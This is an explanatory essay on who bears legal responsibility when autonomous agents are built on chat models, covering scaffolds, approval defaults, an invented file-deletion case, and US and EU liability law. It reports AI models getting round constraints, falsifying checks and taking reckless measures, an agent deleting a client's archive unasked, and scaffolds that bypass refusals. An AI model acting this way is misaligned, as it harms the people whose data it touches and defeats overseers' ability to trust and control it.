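# Who is responsible when others build autonomous agents on chat models

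## How a scaffold turns a chat model into an agent, and who is involved

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text in reply. The most familiar kind is the chat model, which its developer trains mainly to reply to a person's messages, one turn at a time. A chat model cannot delete a file or send an email on its own because it only produces text. To make that possible, someone has to write software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out the actions it chooses. Engineers call this software a scaffold, or a harness. The model and its scaffold together make an agent, a system that can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement.

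The people who supply these parts often don't know each other. One company trains the model, a programmer writes the scaffold and gives it away, and somebody else downloads the scaffold, connects it to the model and runs the agent. If the agent damages a third party's property, it is not obvious who should be held responsible.

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act, the EU's main statute on AI, does not define "AI agent". An agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model (the Act's category for models that can do many different tasks) and also count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply to it. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

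### The agent loop

At the centre of every scaffold is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the one in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and other scaffolds differ mostly in detail:

1. A person states a goal.
2. The scaffold builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains the goal, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and some facts about the surroundings, such as which folder is open.
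3. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns an output.
4. The scaffold parses the output. It is either a final message for the person or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a particular tool with particular inputs.
5. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, provided its settings allow that.
6. The scaffold adds the result to the end of the prompt and goes back to step 3.
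7. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call in it, or when the scaffold hits some limit of its own.

Bolin follows a small job through these steps. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The model's first output holds a short piece of reasoning and a tool call, a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. Bolin skips the calls in between, presumably the ones that write the diagram. The last output is a plain sentence reporting that the diagram is there, and since it contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user can type again. (In Bolin's example the user complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and a new turn starts with the whole history attached.)

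The user in this example sees one request and one reply. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls between the two.

Steps 4 and 7 leave more room for choice than the list suggests. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, checks the inputs of each tool call against the tool's declared format before running it, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. If a model prints a tool call as ordinary text, OpenClaw does not execute it, but may ask the model once to reissue it through the proper channel. The model's supplier also has some control over when the loop stops. OpenAI's interface can signal that a turn is unfinished, and OpenClaw then requests another response even if the last one contained only text. Some stops don't depend on the model. OpenClaw limits the time for each attempt, and Nous Research's *Agent loop*, the documentation for the Hermes scaffold, describes calls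 that a user can interrupt halfway.

### Which part supplies what

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) divides the loop more finely, into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of them. Reasoning, planning and action selection take place in the model's output. The scaffold handles execution and observation, and its control flow determines whether the loop repeats.

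The model determines the content of each step, including which command comes next, how good the plan is, and whether a strange result leads to a change of course. It has also been trained to refuse harmful requests. Most of what makes an agent dangerous, or safe to leave unsupervised with one's files, comes from outside the model.

A model can act only through the tools on the scaffold's list, and several parties may supply those tools. In Bolin's example, Codex provides the command-line tool, OpenAI's model service provides a web search tool, and a server that the user added provides a weather tool.

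Permissions determine what those tools can access. Codex runs its command-line tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. The sandbox covers only that tool, and according to Bolin, tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Codex also puts a description of the sandbox into the prompt, with instructions on when to ask the user before running a command. These instructions depend on the model following them, while the sandbox applies regardless of what the model outputs.

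A scaffold may also include approval steps, where a person must agree before it acts. Shahriar and colleagues grade systems from level 0 to level 3. A level 0 system only makes recommendations, level 1 is a copilot, level 2 needs approval at critical points, and level 3 plans and acts from end to end with little or no human intervention. The grade describes how much authority people have given the system, not how capable the model is. A level 1 copilot and a level 3 agent can run on the same model and differ only in whether a human approves each action.

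In practice, one line in a settings file can determine this. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists the options for commands on a real machine, from blocking all of them to running all of them. An ordinary installation runs everything by default, without prompting the user, while a sandbox denies commands by default. If the owner switches the prompts on, OpenClaw blocks any command that needs approval when nobody is there to give it. Approval is still no substitute for limited access, because an approved command can change any file that the machine's own permissions let it reach. Kilo's *Exec Approvals* describes the opposite default for a hosted version of OpenClaw, which has the same scaffold and might use the same model. There the agent can't run any commands on the host until the customer has listed the permitted ones.

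A model does nothing until something calls it, so running unattended also depends on software. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the setup process creates a job named "Proactive check" that by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes, without a message from anyone. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes the result as a permanent background program that reads files, sends emails and runs commands while its owner sleeps.

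A model can take in only so much text in one call, so the scaffold has to select what to keep as the history grows. Codex, for example, replaces a long history with a shorter substitute once it passes a threshold. Such rules can change what an agent does even when the model is the same. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) compared loops that kept their whole history with loops that kept only the most recent part, and found that planted text had a more lasting effect in the loops that kept everything.

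Models are still not interchangeable. Codex can work with any model service that uses the same technical protocol, but its makers also bundle separate instructions for particular models, which suggests that a scaffold tuned for one model may do worse with another. Whether an agent deletes the wrong folder depends on the model and scaffold together. The division above only shows who could have changed each part.

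### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The idea of putting a chat model in a loop became widely known in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Sixteen days later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video game company, published a free program called AutoGPT. It asked the user for an agent's name, role, objective and up to five sub-goals, then called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue them. At about the same time the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a shorter script built around a to-do list. It had the model carry out the first task, add new tasks based on the result and reorder the list.

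Neither worked very well. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating the same sub-task, and every pass through the loop cost money. It did, however, establish a division of labour in which different parties could supply the model, the loop and the goal. One user set up a copy named ChaosGPT and gave it the objective of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some rude tweets. OpenAI had supplied the model but had written neither the loop nor the goal.

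OpenClaw belongs to a later generation. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in late November 2025, under the first of several names. It runs on the owner's computer, takes orders through messaging apps such as Telegram or Signal, and sends its prompts to a model the owner chooses. Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits (recorded code changes) from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by 15 February 2026. An online guide titled *OpenClaw* reported 373,000 stars in May. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August, and OpenClaw credits 933 contributors for that release alone.

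A star is a bookmark, so these numbers measure interest and are a poor guide to how many copies are running. Better evidence of real use is that Tencent and Z.ai, two large Chinese technology companies, announced services built on OpenClaw, and that the Chinese authorities restricted it on office computers in state enterprises in March 2026.

### What has changed since 2023

People usually describe the problem as someone turning a chat model into an agent, although nobody designed it for that. This description was fair in 2023, when OpenAI sold GPT-4 as a model for conversation and answering questions, and AutoGPT was an experiment that someone outside the company had built on it.

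It no longer fits the leading models. OpenAI writes its own scaffold and trains models to go with it; one of the instruction files inside Codex is for a model named gpt-5.2-codex. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, can operate a computer without any add-on. Anthropic goes further in one respect by offering its loop to others. Its *How the agent loop works* introduces a kit that lets developers embed the loop of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in their own applications and set the tools, the permissions and a limit on costs. A company that distributes such a kit should expect people to build agents with it.

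The parties have also become harder to separate. Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, and OpenClaw passed to a foundation that OpenAI sponsors (Adela, 2026, *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*).

"Never designed for it" still fits older models, small models that people run on their own computers, and models tuned only for chat. (GPT-4 itself is no longer relevant, since OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service in October 2026.) Developers of other models expected them to be used as agents, but may not have expected a particular agent with its specific tools, a password to a storage system and the approval prompts switched off. Whether a developer should answer for settings it did not plan for is a harder question than whether it should answer for a use it never had in mind, because it can usually foresee the general kind of problem but not the particular case.

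### The parties, and an invented case

Three main parties are involved besides the person harmed. The model developer trains and releases the model. The scaffold developer writes and distributes the scaffold. The operator sets up the agent and runs it for its own purposes. The AI Act uses different terms, which do not match these roles exactly. A "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, so both kinds of developer can be providers. A "deployer" is close to the operator.

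One company can hold two roles, as OpenAI does with Codex. There may also be more than three parties. Kilo hosts OpenClaw and chooses the defaults, but it neither wrote the software nor uses it for its customers' purposes. Whoever wrote the weather tool is also involved.

The following case is invented and deliberately simple. M sells access to a chat model over the internet. S, an independent programmer, gives away a scaffold that runs unattended and, as distributed, runs commands without asking first. O is a firm that keeps its own files and its clients' files on one shared storage system. O downloads S's scaffold, connects it to M's model under a paid account and gives the agent access to the shared storage. One evening an employee of O tells the agent to free up space.

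The scaffold sends the goal and the list of tools to the model. The model returns a call to list the folders by size. The scaffold runs it and sends back the result, which shows that nobody has opened the largest folder for three years. The model returns a command to delete that folder. The scaffold runs the command, and the storage system deletes the folder because O's password permits it. The model then returns a cheerful message about how much space is now free.

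The folder was a private client's personal archive of photographs, letters and recordings, and had no business use. It had no usable backup. A data-recovery company restored the archive for €40,000.

No hacker was involved, and nobody meant any harm. The model had little reason to refuse, since deleting old files is an ordinary way to clear space and nothing in the prompt marked this folder as special. The case leaves open whether M's terms allowed unattended use, whether M advertised the model for agent work, and what warnings S gave, because the competing views depend on these facts.

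### Three senses of "answer for"

People can mean different things when they say that M, S or O should answer for the lost archive, so those who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different kinds of responsibility.

The first sense is regulatory. A company may owe duties to a public authority, such as testing a product, keeping records or telling people they are dealing with a machine. For example, the AI Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents meant to interact with people or generate content, according to the European Commission. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if the breach harmed nobody. The fine goes to the state, so it would not cover the client's €40,000 loss in the invented case.

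Liability to the injured person is what the client cares about: who must pay compensation. Here the law has two main standards.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The client would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. What counts as reasonable depends largely on how the cost of a precaution compares with the likelihood and size of the harm. Suppose one clean-up in 500 destroys something that costs €40,000 to restore, an expected loss of €80 per clean-up. A prompt asking an employee to confirm each deletion might take two minutes, or a euro or two of working time. If employees read such prompts, O looks careless for leaving them out. This calculation is much harder for M, because a model that paused more often before deleting things would also pause in the 499 clean-ups that were fine, for every customer M has.

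Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, so a party can be liable even if it took every sensible precaution. Many legal systems apply it to activities such as blasting, and to manufacturers of defective products. The client would still have to prove the loss and its cause, and in a product case also that the product was defective, but not what M's engineers or O's managers should have done differently. That matters a good deal when the evidence is in someone else's training data or log files.

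The third sense is contractual. M's terms of service might forbid unattended use, or make O reimburse M for any claims that arise from it. S's licence might resemble OpenClaw's MIT License, which offers the software "as is" and disclaims liability. Terms like these mostly settle how M, S and O divide a loss among themselves. If O pays the client the €40,000, its contract with M may decide whether O can get any of it back. The client signed nothing with M or S, so their terms generally cannot take away any claim the client has against them under ordinary law.

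## The view that whoever adds the autonomy answers for it

In the case of the deleted archive, M sold a model that returns text, and somebody else arranged for that text to delete files. On one view, that other person, the converter, should pay. A converter is someone other than the original maker who turns a product into an autonomous one.

The first argument for this view is that the converter, who turns the chat model into an agent, chooses to remove the person who would ordinarily read each reply and decide what to do about it. The model developer doesn't make that choice. The converter also knows what the agent can reach. The developer receives a prompt with a list of folders and can't tell scratch files from someone's family photographs, while the people who chose the tools and handed over the password can check. They also gain from the change, in saved wages or in sales, and it seems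 fair that whoever benefits from a risk should answer for the harm it causes. Finally, only the converter can test the finished product, because the developer can try its model in a hundred scaffolds but not in one that somebody will write next year.

Another argument concerns incentives. If M had to pay for the harm caused by any agent built on its model, it would have reason to restrict the model for all its customers, including those who only chat with it. A converter who expected to pay could instead put the approval prompt back.

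### Converted cars in Florida and California

Two American states wrote versions of this view into their car laws in 2012. Florida's version is section 316.86 of its statutes (Florida Senate, *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle*, 2024). Suppose a firm fits cameras and a steering motor to an ordinary car, and the converted car swerves into a cyclist. If the cyclist sues the carmaker over a defect that the conversion or the added equipment caused, the carmaker has a defence and must be dismissed from the case. The protection doesn't apply if the defect "was present in the vehicle as originally manufactured", as it would be if the carmaker had shipped the car with bad brakes.

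Florida's rule concerns liability to the injured person, and it only removes a defendant. The cyclist must still establish the converter's liability under ordinary law, and may get nothing if the converter has gone bankrupt.

California's rule is mostly regulatory. Under section 38750(a)(5) of its Vehicle Code, restated in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), the "manufacturer" of autonomous technology is the person who "modifies the vehicle by installing autonomous technology" if the carmaker didn't fit it. Before testing on public roads, the manufacturer needs $5 million of insurance or an equivalent. Before general use, it must apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and certify, among other things, that a driver can easily switch the system off and that the car stores its sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision. The DMV's newer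 rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, also call for a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case may describe how the changes affect the original vehicle's safety features. One would want a similar description from someone who puts a loop around a chat model.

All of this applies only to vehicles that California defines as autonomous, which excludes those with only driver assistance such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The definition begins at Level 3 on the scale of 0 to 5 used by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system monitors the road itself in limited conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. Installing a retrofit kit that keeps the driver supervising, such as the Comma One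 discussed later, therefore doesn't make the installer a manufacturer. But the California DMV can look beyond a product's labeling to demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage when determining its level, and the state's definition includes vehicles designed "with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above.

A similar threshold for agents would fall roughly where the approval prompts stop. It would be much easier to cross, because an agent's owner can switch off the prompts by editing a settings file, while turning a Level 2 car into a Level 3 car takes engineering. A scaffold developer could stay below the threshold by shipping the software with prompts on, and each user who turned them off would become the converter. OpenClaw, which runs commands without approval by default, would already be above the threshold.

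### The hole in the safety gate

Outside car law, the view's best support is a defence that American courts allow manufacturers when someone else's substantial modification makes a safe product dangerous. The leading New York case is Robinson v. Reed-Prentice, from 1980. According to Lewis's case summary, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, 17-year-old Gerald Robinson operated a plastic moulding machine for Plastic Jewel Parts. His employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate to suit its own production, and the machine crushed or trapped his hand through the opening. He won at trial against the manufacturer, but the state's highest court dismissed his claims.

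The New York Court of Appeals revisited its reasoning in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A manufacturer must design a product that is safe when sold, but it doesn't have to make abuse impossible, and it isn't responsible when a third party destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Reed-Prentice had known about the holes its customer had made.

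Model developers know that people run agents unattended, but under Robinson this knowledge alone would not make them liable.

Hoover also shows that a maker can't use the defence if its product was unsafe to begin with. Peter Smith, a farmer, owned a machine for digging post holes, with a plastic shield over a spinning joint. The shield kept hitting the ground and eventually broke. Smith took it off and never replaced it, although a new one cost $40 and took at most half an hour to fit. He lent the machine to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter, Jessica Bowers, lost an arm when her jacket caught in the exposed joint. The manufacturer and sellers relied on Robinson, but lost because Bowers had evidence that the shield was badly designed from the start. The jury awarded about $8.8 million and put 67% of the fault on the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger, 30% on Smith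 and 3% on the stepfather.

One judge dissented, and his opinion states the converter view well. The machine was safe as long as the shield stayed on, and Smith had ignored large printed warnings not to run it without one. The judge asked whether anyone would hesitate to make the farmer pay if he and the designer were equally able to. He thought the jury had simply chosen the party with more money.

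Wilensky, Schaerf and Kelly (2014), in *Foreseeability and the Erosion of the Material Alteration Defense*, describe New York's Robinson defence as fairly absolute compared with the law of many other states, and say that Hoover brought New York closer to them by sending more of these disputes to juries. The defence also has an older exception, which applies when a maker deliberately builds a product to "permit or encourage its use without a designed safety feature" (New York Courts, *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc*). A company that sells a kit for building agents, with a setting that turns off approvals, ought to worry about this exception.

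The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, so product liability rules may not apply to it. The rule in Robinson also applies to a product as it was when it left the manufacturer's hands, but a model that M runs on its own servers never leaves them, and M can retrain it or cut O off at any time. A model that people download and run themselves fits better. O also hasn't altered the model, whereas the machine in Robinson had a hole drilled in it. O's agent uses exactly the model that M's chat customers use, but without a person reading the output, and M never supplied that person.

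### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a modification rule specifically for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It would let people sue the developer of an AI system for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and would make the developer strictly liable for a system in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A deployer, meaning whoever uses or operates the system, would normally face less liability, but one that makes a "substantial modification" would be liable as if it were the developer.

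So far this resembles the converter view, but the definition of substantial modification limits it considerably. A change counts only if it alters the system's purpose, function or manner of use and the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A change that the developer could reasonably have anticipated therefore isn't a substantial modification under the bill, whereas under Robinson, foreseeing the modification doesn't make the manufacturer liable. Since the large AI companies now expect their models to run inside other people's scaffolds, adding a loop and some tools would seldom qualify. A more unusual change might, such as connecting a children's tutoring model to a bank account.

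Even a real modification would protect the developer only against the strict liability claim, and only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. The developer would still be open to claims for careless design or missing warnings.

In June 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed five sponsors for the bill and no action since its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Blackburn's office has published a broader AI bill that includes a title with nearly the same section headings.

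Hawley has meanwhile taken up a different formula. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a plan that he announced on 29 September 2026. AI companies would be liable if they designed a system recklessly, and users if they deployed one recklessly. He introduced the bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, and it deals with hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. As the reporters describe them, neither proposal singles out the person who added the autonomy. (EU law has modification rules of its own, in Article 25 of the AI Act and in its product liability law, and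 they get a section below.)

### Whether the defect was there from the start

Florida's exception and the Hoover ruling both depend on whether the product was already defective when the maker sold it. An engineer can usually determine that for brakes. For a model, however, a critic of the converter view can easily argue that the scaffold only ran commands the model wrote, so any fault in those commands was already in the model when M released it. If that is right, the exception applies in nearly every case and M nearly always pays.

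Defenders of the view can reply that whether something is a defect depends on what the product was for. A car with slightly loose steering may be fine for the human drivers it was sold to, who correct for it without noticing, but useless for a robot. Similarly, a chat model can reasonably write "you could delete this folder" to someone who will check the folder first.

This reply works better for some errors than for others. If the storage system had reported that an employee opened the folder yesterday, and the model misread this as three years ago, the mistake would have misled a chat user too, so on any reading the flaw was there before the conversion. The failure to ask before deleting is different because it does no damage when a person has to carry out the deletion. If the model was sold only for conversation, anyone who accepts the point about the steering should hold the converter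 responsible for that failure. But the same failure in a model sold to run tools unattended is a flaw in what the developer sold. Most leading models are now sold for unattended tool use, so the converter view protects their developers much less than it would have protected OpenAI in 2023.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could not escape liability by showing that nobody intended the tendency, because the Act's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". The injured person would still usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The client might propose a model that always asks before an irreversible deletion, and M would reply that such a model would burden users with needless questions.

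Refusals raise the same problem. If a scaffold developer writes standing instructions to get around a model's refusals, that is like cutting the hole in the gate in Robinson, which suggests that the scaffold developer is responsible. If the refusals stop working after a long run of tool calls, the better comparison is the plastic shield in Smith, which broke in ordinary use. A later section covers experiments that can help show which of these happens.

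### Free code and authors without money

The argument for this view assumes that a single party chose to add the autonomy, knew the tools, took the profit and could test the result. A start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model and sells it as a finished service fits that description well. S doesn't fit it, because S gave the scaffold away, earned nothing, has never seen O's storage system and may never have run the software with M's model. A project like OpenClaw, with hundreds of contributors, is an even harder case because it isn't clear which of them added the autonomy.

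One reply is that S is the wrong party to hold responsible, because the converter is whoever puts the parts together. The car laws support this, since California's definition covers the person who installs the technology, who was O in the invented case. This reading comes close to making the operator responsible, but the assembler and the operator can be different parties. Kilo, for example, hosts OpenClaw for customers and so assembles agents that other people run.

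This reply somewhat understates S's responsibility. S set the scaffold to run commands without asking, and that default applies to everyone who never opens the settings. S could change it in perhaps an afternoon. Few other precautions in the chain would take so little effort, which is a reason to hold S to a duty of reasonable care even if O installed the scaffold.

But a duty on someone with no money does little for the client. California deals with this by requiring firms to show they can pay before they test cars. Under an older version of its testing rules, the DMV let a firm insure itself only if it could show a net worth of at least $5 million over three years. A similar rule for scaffolds would ensure that victims got paid, but it would also end most free scaffolds, or at least drive their authors to publish anonymously. It would also be harder to enforce for code, which anyone can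 copy, than for cars, which have number plates and which the police can stop.

The AI LEAD Act would allow a deployer to be held liable for what the developer would have owed if the developer is insolvent or a court can't reach it. The deployer could then try to recover the money. An injured person would at least have someone local to sue. The deployer would bear the risk that the software's author can't pay, which may be fair for a firm that took the scaffold for free but less fair for a pensioner who did the same.

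A defender of the converter view could also object, much as the dissent in Hoover did, that all this confuses who is to blame with who can pay. That distinction may not help the client, who has a €40,000 bill.

### The deleted archive

Under this view, O would bear most of the €40,000 loss in the invented case. O assembled the agent, gave it access to clients' files as well as O's own, and left the approval prompts off. Only O could have tested the agent on a copy of O's storage first. S might owe a share for the default setting if the client can prove that S was careless. S's licence would probably stop O from passing the loss on to S.

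M pays nothing, provided the model was sound for the use M sold it for. On the facts given, the model didn't misread anything or violate any instruction. If M had advertised it for unattended file management, its failure to check the folder's contents would look more like an original defect, and M would remain a defendant under both Florida's exception and Hoover.

If the case arose in the United States and the AI LEAD Act were law, the outcome would depend on the same open facts. With that advertisement, O's set-up would be an intended use and not a modification. The court would dismiss O from the case as long as M was a party and able to pay, and the client would have to prove a claim against M. If M's terms had forbidden unattended use and O knew it, O could be liable as a developer for intentional misuse. M could still be liable too, because the bill's strict liability also covers products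 that are dangerous when people misuse them in a foreseeable way.

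## The view that the model developer answers for uses it could foresee

People who favour developer liability would hold M responsible for harm from any use of its model that it could foresee, even though somebody else wrote the loop and connected the tools. They mostly mean liability to the injured person, although the EU also gives developers regulatory duties to test. They think a manufacturer's knowledge of what customers do with its product should count for much more than it did in the case against Reed-Prentice. The company knew that customers cut holes in the safety gates of its moulding machines, but New York's highest court dismissed the claims of a worker whose hand went through one of the holes.

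It is unclear how far American law supports them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that liability gaps remain, "especially for AI model developers". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' behavior. These gaps matter more because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

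*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most detailed defence of developer liability. It argues for negligence, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, and against most forms of strict liability.

### What developers sell and what they know

A developer can no longer easily say that agents are someone else's idea, as OpenAI could of AutoGPT in 2023. *Acting with AI* (2026), an article on tort law, describes personal agents that send messages for their users across WhatsApp, Slack and Discord, and a social network for agents, Moltbook, that claimed more than a million registered accounts. The key design principle in Anthropic's guide to its kit for building agents, which Ramakrishnan quotes, is to "give your agents a computer". The developer also earns more when agents work autonomously. M bills O each time the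 loop calls the model, so an agent that makes 200 calls to finish a job brings in far more than an employee who asks one question.

Developers also know a good deal about how their models misbehave. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent several developers a questionnaire for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. In the passage Ramakrishnan reproduces, companies reported models that got round constraints, falsified checks and took "reckless excessive measures" to finish a difficult task. S and O would probably learn of such behaviour only when something went wrong.

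A developer can also correct a fault for all its customers at once. An article in Lawfare argues that the developer of an agent or system is generally best placed to deal with its risks, through choices about training data, model design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through its prices. (Most of the choices on that list belong to whoever trained the model, although the article's "developer" could also be a firm that only built the scaffold.)

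In an invented example, agents running M's model do a million clean-ups a year. At the earlier figure of €80 in expected losses per clean-up, they would cause expected losses of €80 million a year. Training the model to look for a backup before it deletes anything might cost M €2 million and prevent half of those losses. No single operator would spend €2 million to protect its own files, and most couldn't retrain the model.

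The model developer can also pay for the harm, at least in ordinary accidents. Even the largest developers may not have enough money to cover a catastrophe, and this affects which legal standard works best. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster. The chance of the disaster is 1% with a basic safety programme costing $10 million, 0.5% with an advanced one costing $50 million, and 0.1% with a comprehensive one costing $200 million.

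The developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced programme would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million in expected losses, even though the move would reduce expected harm by $1 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable, it costs the developer $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one ($10 million plus a 1% chance of losing the $5 billion). Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the better incentive. On these numbers, negligence still wouldn't lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive programme, because $200 million is much more than the liability it would avoid.

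### The meat grinder without its guard

The best precedent for this view is another New York case about a missing guard. In 1993, 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost his hand and part of his forearm while feeding meat into a grinder at the grocery store where he worked. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a safety guard, but someone removed the guard while the store owned the machine. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart knew that many buyers removed the guards, and it began putting warnings on its machines the year after it made this one.

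Under Robinson, Liriano couldn't sue over the machine's design. A federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether he could still sue for failure to warn, and in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) the New York court said he could. A manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of a modification it can foresee, even if that modification would defeat a design claim. The judges reasoned that designing a machine nobody can tamper with is difficult and expensive, while a warning costs little.

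Hobart also argued that everybody knows meat grinders are dangerous. The federal court upheld the verdict against it in 1999, pointing out that a new employee can also learn from a warning that a guard exists and that nobody has to work without one.

The model developer, M, could similarly warn developers that its model sometimes deletes files without checking whether anyone needs them, and tell them that a scaffold should require approval for commands that nobody can undo. This would be more useful than saying that the model "may make mistakes", which is as general as a label saying that grinders are sharp. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* anticipates claims over missing warnings. In its example, an agent gets into other people's systems by itself, and the plaintiff argues that the vendor should have warned deployers about the foreseeable risks of letting it run autonomously.

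Getting the warning to the right person is difficult. Hobart could put a sticker where the worker's hands would be. M's documentation would probably reach S, who wrote the code that calls the model, but might never reach the employee who asked for more space. S may also ignore the warning. Even a successful claim may recover little from the manufacturer. The jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a second jury then found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury.

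### Makers of parts

M could reply that it made only a part and that somebody else made the machine. American law has a rule for suppliers of parts, set out in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, in section 5 of its *Restatement Third of Torts: Products Liability*. The supplier is liable if the part itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm. Otherwise, the supplier isn't liable for harm caused by what others build with the part.

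This rule protects a developer that only sells access to a sound model. Giving technical advice about a part doesn't by itself count as substantial participation, so publishing instructions for tool calls probably wouldn't count either. A developer that sends its engineers to help a customer choose the tools and permissions for a particular agent is much more exposed to liability. Developers that supply the loop as well as the model, as Anthropic does with its kit, fall in between, because they have designed much of the agent without knowing what the customer will connect it to.

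*Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) was a US Supreme Court case about products that need a dangerous addition to work. Manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos insulation or parts to run as intended. Much of it arrived without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the manufacturers, who argued that they had no duty to warn about material they hadn't supplied.

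The Court held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product counts as requiring a part if, for example, the maker directs customers to add it or the product would be useless without it. The Court rejected a test of foreseeability alone, because most products can foreseeably be combined with many others.

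A chat model works in a chat window without an agent scaffold, but a model sold to do a day's programming on its own requires one, because it can't do the job without a loop and tools. The comparison with DeVries is less close on the danger, because asbestos was harmful in any pump, while some scaffolds ask before deleting a folder and others don't. M's customers need some scaffold, but they don't need one with the approval prompts off. A court that applied DeVries to M would therefore most naturally require warnings about dangers that come with any scaffold. The court would first have to decide whether to apply the case, because DeVries is a maritime decision and relied partly on the law's special concern for sailors.

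California's highest court had sided with the manufacturers on similar facts in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), which involved valves and pumps on a warship. Ramakrishnan cites the court's reasoning that makers of sound parts could hardly insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might contain them, and thinks it may apply even more strongly to models that can do almost anything. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer gives a university a copy of its newest model, the university carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless, and treats careless scaffolding the same way.

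Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that liability should attach to specific applications of a technology and not to base models. Ramakrishnan calls it "indefensible" to hold that developers should never be liable for enabling other people's wrongful uses, but leaves open how far their liability should extend.

The exception in the university example may matter for agents, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt. If S's standing instructions tell the model never to ask for confirmation, M has that text on its servers. Unlike a pump maker, M may therefore have a reason to suspect S of carelessness, although it would have to search millions of prompts to find those instructions, and its business customers may not want it to look.

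### How much a developer has to foresee

Whether M could foresee the harm depends on how specifically a court describes it, and the two sides' lawyers will disagree about that. Almost everyone who deploys an agent with access to files can foresee that it might delete something valuable, but nobody at M could have predicted that its model would treat three years without a visitor as a reason to delete one particular client's photographs.

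Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that judges should define foreseeable harm in broad categories, such as physical injury from an agent's malfunction or misuse, in states where foreseeability helps determine whether the defendant owed a duty of care. Abungu's reason is that developers chose to put accuracy and efficiency ahead of systems that people can understand and predict. They shouldn't escape liability because of their own engineering decisions, even though they often describe opacity and unpredictability as inherent in the technology. Courts would still look at the detailed facts when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

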